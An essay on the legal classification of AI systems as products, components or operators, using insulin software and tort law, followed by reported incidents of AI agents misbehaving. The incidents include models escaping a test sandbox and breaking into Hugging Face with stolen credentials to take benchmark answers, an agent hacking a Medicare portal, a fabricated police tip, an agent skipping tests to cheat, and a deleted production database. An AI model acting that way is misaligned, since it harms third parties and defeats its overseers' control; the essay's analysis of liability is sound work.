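# Should AI systems be regulated as products, components, or operators?

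## Three ways the law can classify an AI system

The law can treat an AI system as a product, a component or an operator. A product is a thing that a company sells, and the legal question is whether it was safe enough to sell. A component is a part that one company supplies for a larger system that someone else assembles. An operator does a job that calls for skill, such as driving a car or prescribing a drug, so classifying an AI system as an operator means treating the system itself as doing the job. The choice affects what gets checked before the system is used, what a victim has to prove after an injury, and who pays.

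Most of the relevant law is older than modern AI. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, developed around manufactured goods. Functional safety, the engineering discipline of making control and protection systems reliable enough to keep risk tolerable, developed around industrial equipment, and professional licensing developed around people. None of these neatly fits goal-directed misbehavior by AI agents, in which a system causes harm by pursuing an objective through means its developer and user did not want, although nothing broke and no user was malicious.

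### One insulin program, described three ways

Many people with diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over years, while too much can cause confusion or unconsciousness within hours, and can kill. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness, so a program that calculates it from a glucose sensor can do a great deal of good, but a mistake in the program can do serious harm.

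The first option is to classify an AI system as a product. In September 2026 the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, had cleared its prescription app MODI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*, the app is for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject their insulin. It sends dose recommendations to the patient's phone, and no physician has to configure the starting settings or approve each change. Because the patient acts directly on the app's recommendations, the natural complaint about a badly wrong one is that the app was defective, as a glucose meter might be.

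FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) codified a category for software that calculates drug doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them, so the patient no longer has to act on the calculation. The software needs a sensor to supply readings and a pump to carry out its commands, and other companies may make both. Much of the order therefore deals with how the devices work together. The maker must specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect, show that therapy stays safe when the connection drops, and have a plan for dividing complaints and investigations with the other manufacturers. Some of this software has no user interface. With Medtronic's algorithm for predicting low glucose, which the agency cleared in FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026), the patient uses only the pump or a separate app.

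The third description treats the software as the prescriber. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would, if passed, count AI as a "practitioner" eligible to prescribe drugs. In Utah, an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic already renews prescriptions without a doctor. The state waived the rules that prevented this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*), but by October Utah had expanded the experiment to four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Renewing a prescription is a simpler task than choosing an insulin dose, but the same legal idea applies. If an AI prescriber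 orders the wrong dose, the error looks like bad medical practice, and the obvious test is whether a competent clinician would have ordered that dose.

The code could be identical in all three versions. What differs is the software's relation to the people and machines around it.

### The parties, and two meanings of "operator"

The *developer* is the company that builds and trains an AI model or system; for MODI, that is DreaMed. The *deployer* is the company or person that puts the system to use, such as a clinic that runs a dosing program for its patients. The *user* is the person who works with the system directly. A patient who installs a dosing app at home is both deployer and user. A *third party* is someone harmed who did not build, buy or use the system. Suppose the app recommends too much insulin, and the patient blacks out while driving and hits a cyclist. The cyclist is a third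 party who had no chance to read a warning, refuse the app or bargain over its price.

Individual laws define these roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act. The closest term to "developer" is "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, such as the patient at home.

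"Operator" causes more trouble, because the law uses it in two nearly opposite senses. In the AI Act, it is an umbrella term for the businesses involved: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. In Florida's traffic law, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) makes the automated driving system itself the operator of a self-driving car whenever the system is engaged. Before a 2019 amendment, the operator was the person who switched the system on, under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017).

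Here "operator" means the AI system itself, treated as the one doing the job, as in Florida law. The company running it is the deployer, except in the wording of particular laws. Florida's rule applies for the purposes of one chapter of its statutes. Software classified as an operator still has no money of its own, so a person or company has to pay for the injury. One familiar basis for holding them liable is vicarious liability, which makes one party, such as an employer, answer for wrongs done by another acting for it.

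### Negligence, strict liability and causation

A victim who wants compensation usually turns to tort law, the branch of private law that covers injuries people cause each other outside any contract. The victim, not the state, brings the claim and must show that each element of it is more probable than not, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torts. This standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial.

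*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. UCLA School of Law's *Torts Overview Slides 2023* (2023) break it into injury, duty, breach and causation. In the insulin case, the patient would have to show that they were harmed, that the developer owed them care, that it failed to take that care (by skipping a test, say) and that this failure caused the harm. The standard is objective, so a developer's sincerity is no defense. In the leading case, a farmer tried to keep his haystack from catching fire but made things worse, and the fire spread to a neighbor's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his honest best but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better. Reasonable care is harder to picture for a company training a kind of system that nobody had built a few years earlier.

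Under *strict liability*, a person can be liable for an injury even if they were careful. The older version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), contrasts blasting with driving. A driver has a duty not to injure people carelessly, while someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure people by blasting at all, however careful the work. Product liability is mostly strict, but the victim must show that the product was defective, meaning that it fell short of the safety the law requires.

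Strict liability sounds as if it should make companies more careful. The standard economic analysis in that entry gives a more awkward answer. A precaution that costs $B$ is worth taking when

$$B < p \times L,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the injury it would prevent and $L$ is the size of the loss. Say the expected injury, $p \times L$, is $100. If a precaution costs $90, a rational developer takes it under either rule: under negligence because leaving it out would be unreasonable, and under strict liability because $90 is less than $100. If the precaution costs $110, the developer skips it under either rule. The rules differ in who then bears the loss, which is the patient under negligence and the developer under strict liability. Strict liability therefore makes selling the system more expensive without buying extra care on any one unit.

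That result assumes that courts can identify the precautions a developer failed to take, which is harder with AI. If they cannot, negligence claims fail even where a $90 fix existed, and the developer has less reason to buy the fix. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to identify a missed precaution.

Both rules still require *causation*. Lawyers divide it into two parts, as CALI's law-school lesson *Negligence Elements and Defenses* does. Cause in fact means, roughly, that the harm would not have happened without the conduct. It would be missing if, say, the patient had skipped lunch and would have collapsed even on the correct dose. Proximate cause means that the harm is connected closely enough to the conduct for the law to count it. The cyclist's injury followed from the overdose, but it also depended on the patient's decision to drive.

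Legal scholars disagree about how well existing law can handle AI. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI brings new challenges, but accountability for it is not categorically different from problems that courts have handled for centuries, and negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for things like automated medical equipment. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) is much less confident, arguing that contracts limiting liability and the difficulty of tracing a fault inside an opaque system leave injured people with few options. She also warns that human supervision can shield developers from liability. A developer can blame a patient who must confirm each insulin dose, and in a minority of US states a victim who is even partly responsible can lose the whole claim. Her warning seems right for insulin, because a patient who presses "confirm" usually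 has no way of knowing that the dose is wrong.

### Checks before use and claims after harm

Tort claims arrive after somebody is hurt. Other rules apply before use, and they come in several forms.

*Approval* is permission from a public authority to put a thing on the market. In the US, a new type of medical device automatically falls into class III, which requires full premarket approval, whatever its actual risk. The maker can ask the FDA for a lower class, as Tandem Diabetes Care did in July 2019 for its Control-IQ dosing software. Five months later the agency placed the software in class II, subject to "special controls" such as clinical data, a study showing that intended users can operate it safely, and a log of every command. Later makers of similar software can take a shorter route, the 510(k), by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.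 *Certification* is a finding, often by an independent body, that a system meets a technical standard. In functional safety, the finding may include a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 that limits how often a safety function may fail. A *licence* is revocable permission given to whoever does the work, after a test of competence and under continuing supervision.

A check before use depends on the quality of its evidence. In the trial supporting one phone app that doses insulin, the share of time patients' glucose was in the target range rose from 62% to 70% over six months, according to a summary by Innolitics, a medical-software firm. But the FDA noted that the patients did not fully represent the general population and required a further study after release.

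The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether checking a product in advance or suing afterwards works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. For insulin software, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation. The developer probably knows its algorithm better than any regulator does, which favors liability. Cost also favors liability, because a regulator must review every device while a court hears only the cases that go wrong. But a small startup could not pay for hundreds of deaths, and a family may never learn that a bad dose caused a death in the night. Both favor checks in advance. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and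 Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

### Four questions for every classification

Four questions bring out what a classification does in practice:

1. Whose conduct does the law judge?
2. What must the victim prove?
3. What does somebody check before use?
4. What happens after a failure?

For the insulin program the answers run roughly as follows, leaving aside the many differences between countries.

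| | Product | Component | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct judged | The developer's, through the safety of what it sold | The algorithm's supplier and the company that assembled the system | The dosing decision itself, with a person or company answering for it |
| Proof | A defect that caused the injury | A fault in the part, or in how someone fitted it into the whole | That a competent prescriber would not have ordered the dose |
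| Check before use | Evidence of safety for the intended patients | Reliability, connections to other devices, behavior when a link fails | Competence at the job |
| After a failure | Repair or recall, and compensation | Reading the logs, then dividing the cost among suppliers | Suspension or loss of the permission, and compensation |

The answers depend on records. The FDA's rule for dosing controllers requires the device to store its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Without that log, a patient who received ten units too many could not show whether the algorithm ordered them or the pump delivered them by mistake. An AI prescriber would need a similar log that also includes the information it had when it made each decision.

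One system can also fall under several classifications at once. Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm runs on the insulin pump itself, which makes it a component in the ordinary sense, but the FDA (2025) cleared it as a device in its own right. The prescribing bill would treat an AI both as an operator, like a doctor, and as a product, like a pump. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, an AI counts as a practitioner only if a state statute authorizes it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it as a device.

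An AI system's classification sometimes depends on how its maker describes it. Under EU law, software that uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses may be a medical device, and the decisive criterion is its intended purpose, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The same article points out that this test is weak because the line between informing a clinical decision and driving one depends on stated purpose, while the system's influence depends on how people respond to it. If a company labels its program an adviser but patients inject whatever dose it displays, the program is setting the dose.

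## When an AI system causes harm in pursuit of a goal

An insulin program that recommends a dangerous dose has usually made a mistake, but an AI system that causes harm in pursuit of a goal may be working competently and without error. The harm then comes from the methods it uses to reach the goal.

### What counts as goal-directed misbehavior

The definition requires that the system commit the harmful act as a means to an objective it is pursuing, and that neither the developer nor the user wanted it to use that means. The system must not have broken down, and the user must not be malicious.

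An AI system "pursues an objective" when its actions fit together as steps toward a result and it tries another route when one fails. The phrase does not imply consciousness or desire. Investigators can often see this pattern of behavior in an agent's records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In one example, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code.

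Suppose a clinic puts an AI agent in charge of its insulin program and tells it to increase the share of time that patients' glucose stays in the target range. Several things could go wrong.

| Kind of failure | What happens at the clinic | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The link to the pump fails and no insulin arrives | No, because the system has stopped working |
| Plain error | The agent reads an 8-gram snack as 80 grams and doses for it | No, because the act defeats the objective |
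| Misuse | A nurse with a grudge has the agent overdose a patient | No, because the user is malicious |
| Harmful instruction | A manager tells the agent to delete low readings, and it does | No, because the user wanted the means |
| Goal-directed misbehavior | The agent deletes low readings on its own, and the reported share rises | Yes |

In the last row the clinic's numbers improve while a patient's dangerous lows disappear from the record.

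Error and misbehavior are the hardest pair to tell apart. A useful test is whether the harm would still happen if the agent's false beliefs were corrected. The overdose is an error because it would not happen if the agent read the snack as 8 grams. The agent that deletes readings has no false belief to correct, so its conduct is misbehavior.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, drew a similar distinction after running simulations on models from six companies. In "harmful compliance" a model carries out a harmful request, while in "agentic misalignment" it acts on its own motivations. Goal-directed misbehavior is a wider category than agentic misalignment because the user can supply the objective, as happened at the clinic.

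### Vague instructions and planted text

Every instruction leaves things out. If the manager had said only "get the numbers up", the agent could delete readings without breaking any rule. The sensible test is whether the manager would have allowed the deletion if the agent had asked first. If not, the deletion is goal-directed misbehavior even though nobody had forbidden it. If the manager would not have cared, the case is closer to a harmful instruction.

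After an injury, every manager will claim that they would have refused to allow what the agent did, so a court would do better to ask what clinics ordinarily accept, much as courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would do. The manager may also have been careless in giving a vague goal to an agent that can alter medical records. Deciding that the agent misbehaved therefore does not settle who should pay for the harm.

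In the second borderline case, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that this weakness in its agents may never go away completely, according to OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in an international log of AI incidents and hazards.

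Read literally, the definition covers these attacks, since the user means no harm and nothing has broken. But if the planted text gives the agent its objective, the agent is working for the outsider, and the case should be classified as misuse. If the text only gives the agent an opportunity to misbehave while pursuing its user's goal, the case is goal-directed misbehavior, whoever planted the text. For example, an agent might find a stranger's password on a web page and use it to finish the job its user gave it.

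False information can also come from the developer's side. Anthropic found several test runs in which its models had attacked real systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one real company's website in four separate runs. If the instructions had been accurate, the models would have been doing what Anthropic had asked. The attacks therefore look more like error than misbehavior, though the company was no better off for that.

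### A Medicare portal, a police form and a deleted database

In the clearest documented case, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a routine question about medical spending in June 2026, without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 19 and retrieved both public and non-public data.

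The victim was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It said a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody believed "at this stage" that personal information had been accessed. The known loss is therefore mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal.

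OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but did not email Services Australia until September 10. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. For almost three months, the agency did not know that it might have a claim against anyone. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticized the company's response.

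The false police tip is a case of incomplete instructions. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, the model sent the police an invented tip through a form. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. It had not barred submitting forms, according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny that quotes the company's report.

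The police system flagged the July tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Philadelphia police still objected that Anthropic had taken two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unwanted action, including getting around data restrictions, and describes them all as having "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the damage, but the tip did little harm largely because it was flagged as spam. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

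On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page describes its task as work on a staging environment, a copy of a system that programmers use for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that held the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

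Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and promised new guardrails to prevent a repeat, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Crane had blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway's systems, and in his post's subtitle he complained of an industry "that markets AI safety faster than it ships it".

PocketOS fits the definition less well than the Medicare breach does. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. If the agent mistook the live data for the test copy, the deletion was a plain error that did extensive damage. If it deleted the data to get past an obstacle quickly, without good reason to think the data was disposable, the deletion was goal-directed misbehavior. Crane's loss was the same either way, but the two failures need different fixes. Better labels would help with the first, while the second requires an agent that checks before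 it destroys anything.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collects 24 such incidents from public sources, excluding experiments designed to provoke bad behavior. Most came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Almost everything the public knows about such behavior comes from the companies responsible for it, and the true number of cases could be much higher.

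### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and a more capable internal prototype. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that prompts models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the full extent of the models' abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from doing dangerous cyber work and relied instead on an isolated test environment with very limited network access.

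The models got out of that environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the benchmark's solutions. They then broke into the platform's live systems, partly with stolen credentials, and took the solutions from its database. They also got into accounts on four other online services.

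Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company also had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. When it first disclosed the incident on July 16, it had already reported the matter to law enforcement but could not name who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

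OpenAI attributes the breach to the models being "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and stresses that the behavior was unintended. Although the test required hacking, OpenAI wanted the models to solve the exercises inside the test environment. Breaking into another company to steal the answers would have made the test worthless even if nobody had been hurt, so the breach fits the definition.

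OpenAI's agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to security, so the hacking task cannot be the whole explanation. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade Research argued in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) that this cheating suggests a deeper cause. In OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the worst behavior came when a task might be impossible and the agent had a lot of time and computation to spend on it, according to Fortune (2026).

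In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) faulted the company for never confirming that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. This is a standard negligence argument, and it does not depend on why the models behaved as they did.

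### Whom people blame

Judges and juries partly rely on common sense when they decide what caused an injury. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied such common-sense judgments in five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

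The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen what. The average ratings were:

| Version of the story | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and orders the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

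The first version is misuse, and participants mostly blamed the user. When the AI chose to hack, they mostly blamed the AI, and whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People seem to assign blame based on who chose the means, which is also the criterion in the definition of goal-directed misbehavior.

Participants still judged people more harshly than machines. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the accounts, the human scored 92 for causation and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

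A fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem, and participants rated it about as much a cause as the AI that did the hacking. The user's scores fell, while the AI's hardly moved. So blaming the AI did not lead people to excuse the company that built it. This matters for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and so the only human party to blame.

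The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causation score dropped from 51 to 25, even though the user's part in the story was the same. The planning model scored 69 and the acting tool 78. Describing an AI system as a collection of parts seems to make the person who started it look less responsible, and a deployer's lawyer might use this in a defense.

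The stories stated exactly who did what, whereas a jury has to work that out from logs and conflicting expert testimony. The stories also all involved bank accounts, and nobody had to pay anything as a result of the blame ratings. The results are therefore better evidence of people's initial intuitions than of the outcome of a trial.

### Why the law finds this case hard

Hugging Face's case is a good test of the three classifications because the company was a third party, with no contract with OpenAI about the models and no chance to refuse the risk. The two companies also broadly agree on what happened, which makes the legal questions unusually easy to separate from the factual ones.

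Four legal concepts are hard to apply here. A claimant must show what fell short to establish a *defect*, which is difficult when the models were very good at what the test measured. *Foreseeability* limits liability to the kinds of harm a reasonable person would anticipate, and a warning that models are escaping their tests is not quite a warning that they will steal from a particular company. Much hacking law requires *intent*, but nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind. An *intervening cause* is a later act that breaks the link between one party's conduct and an injury, and it is unclear whether a model's own choice of how to reach its goal can be one.

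Different facts of the breach support different classifications. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so laws about things companies sell fit it awkwardly. But GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market and could do the same thing while working for a paying customer. The models escaped through a flaw in another vendor's software, which OpenAI had installed as part of the test environment. If a human security tester had broken into a stranger's database to pass an exam, people would first ask whether that person should keep working in the field.

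## Whether AI counts as a product

To bring a product liability claim against OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that the models were products. If the court treated them as a service, Hugging Face would usually have to prove negligence. Suppose the insulin app's developer tested it as carefully as anyone could, and it still recommended a fatal dose. The patient's family could still win if the app is a product, but probably not if it is a service.

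In the United States, the gap is narrower than that example suggests. Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most American courts judge claims about dangerous designs by weighing the risks against the benefits, which is close to negligence. Treating AI as a product still shifts the trial's focus from the company's conduct to the product itself. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, considers this a major advantage in AI cases because outsiders can rarely see how developers work.

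### Tangible, sold and mass-produced

In the 19th century, someone injured by a badly made product could generally sue only the business that had sold it to them. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a car owner sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. After that, even an injured pedestrian could sue. As mass production spread, judges began to favor strict liability, reasoning that buyers could not inspect a factory's processes, while the manufacturer could test its goods and spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, adopted strict liability for defective products.

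The typical product in these cases was a physical thing that a business made in quantity and sold. A service was a person's work, which one California court described as "direct human action or human performance". Its quality depends on the person's skill and judgment, whereas an expert can measure a fault in an article. Courts therefore did not hold doctors, accountants and architects strictly liable. Some also refused to apply strict liability where there was no mass market. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product, and an Ohio court held the same of a one-of-a-kind swimming pool, whose builder had no large group of buyers to share the cost of an accident.

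Software is hard to classify as a product. A company can supply identical code to millions of people, but the code is not physical, and customers often pay for access without receiving a copy. The Restatement (Third), published in 1998, compares mass-market software to goods and custom software to services. On that basis, Sharkey thinks ChatGPT looks like a product because everyone uses the same underlying code, while an agent trained on one law firm's documents to imitate its style looks more like a service.

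Courts had to decide whether information counts as a product before AI. One federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because the publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to anyone. Another, in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), rejected claims by people who became severely ill from eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. That court thought a chart resembled a physical product, while a guidebook was "pure thought and expression". Since then, someone has been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom. People act directly on an AI system's answer, as a pilot acts on a chart, but the answer is written in sentences, like the guidebook.

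### Europe's answer by legislation

The European Union settled most of this question in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive's definition of a product includes software, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example. Software counts whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its developer is treated as the manufacturer. The 1985 directive it replaces had left lawyers unsure whether software was a product.

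Services as such remain outside the Directive, so if a clinic's AI agent overdosed a patient, the patient could bring a no-fault claim against the developer but would need some other legal basis for suing the clinic over its care. Information is also outside. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new Directive does not clearly settle the case of a chatbot that gave the same tip. The chatbot would be software, and therefore a product, but the harm would still come from information that the reader chose to follow.

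The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which still appears in the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A correction made the start date a day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but the law treats an AI system as a new product once an update or the system's own continuous learning substantially modifies it. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the system's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on the market, would therefore come under the new rules only after a substantial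 modification, and lawyers will probably disagree about which updates qualify.

A directive instructs governments to change their own law, and a victim cannot normally rely on it directly against a private company. Much therefore depends on whether the victim's country has acted:

- Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws by late summer 2026, as Reed Smith reported, and Slovakia has since done the same, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*.
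- Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told readers of a German technology site.
- Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills in Wolf Theiss's latest update. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if its parliament misses the deadline.
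- In Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, Reed Smith had found no public progress at all by late summer.

So for some time after 9 December, two people injured by the same chatbot in neighboring countries may have different rights.

### Design and content in American courts

The United States has no equivalent statute, so judges have decided the question case by case, mostly in lawsuits over social media. Two courts in California, each handling a large group of these cases, disagreed. The state court rejected the product liability claims, reasoning that product liability presupposes "a static thing", while each user's experience of a social media platform differs even though the algorithm is the same. The federal court asked whether each platform feature was more like a physical object or more like ideas and expression. Sharkey recounts that it accepted several features as products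 on this basis, including endless feeds and the lack of limits on screen time.

The families in state court could still sue for negligence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said that using their platforms as a child had damaged her mental health. People harmed by software can evidently win even when it isn't classified as a product. But her case was part of a large, coordinated litigation, and her lawyers could obtain the companies' internal documents. Few people with a single injury from an AI agent will have those advantages.

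The best-known American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and nothing had yet been proved. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

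The judge's distinction between design and content answers a free-speech defense. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits damages awards for speech as well as censorship, so a developer can argue that a chatbot's words are speech and that a jury may not award damages for them. Character Technologies made this argument, partly by claiming that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. The judge allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. A court may not need to decide that question when the claim is about a missing age check, because the company could add one without changing what the chatbots write.

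A chatbot's design is much harder to separate from its speech when the complaint is about training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping people talking, and the model learns to encourage a user who is in danger. The reward is a design choice, but it can only hurt the user through words. The developer can fairly object that liability for this kind of training is liability for what the chatbot says. I think the best reply is that no person chose those words or meant to express anything by them, but the Supreme Court might not accept it. Plaintiffs are hedging. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, pleaded both strict product liability and negligence when they sued OpenAI in August 2025.

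This problem mostly doesn't arise with goal-directed misbehavior. When OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's database, computers carried out the commands that did the damage, and nobody had to read or believe anything. The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is an exception, because it could have done serious harm only if a detective had believed it.

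### A bill in New Jersey and a judgment in Hangzhou

Legislators can decide by statute whether AI counts as a product. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims and set rules for their content and users' data. A committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Assembly's appropriations committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has a stake in the bill, which supporters say is based on a model that EPIC wrote with two other advocacy groups. In the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

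A state law of this kind would end the argument about tangibility, but defendants could still raise a First Amendment defense, which a state cannot remove by statute. A law written for chatbots might also miss the cases that matter most for outsiders, such as an agent breaking into the server of someone who never had a conversation with it.

In December 2025, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite answer from New Jersey's bill. A man named Liang had asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus, Sixth Tone reported. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost.

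*Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains why a Chinese court classified a chatbot as a service rather than a product. The court reasoned partly that generative AI has no standardized, stable qualities that anyone could inspect, and partly that strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation. It therefore asked whether the company had been careless, and found that the company had done enough by displaying clear warnings and using the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The court added that a service offering health care or counseling would have to meet a higher standard.

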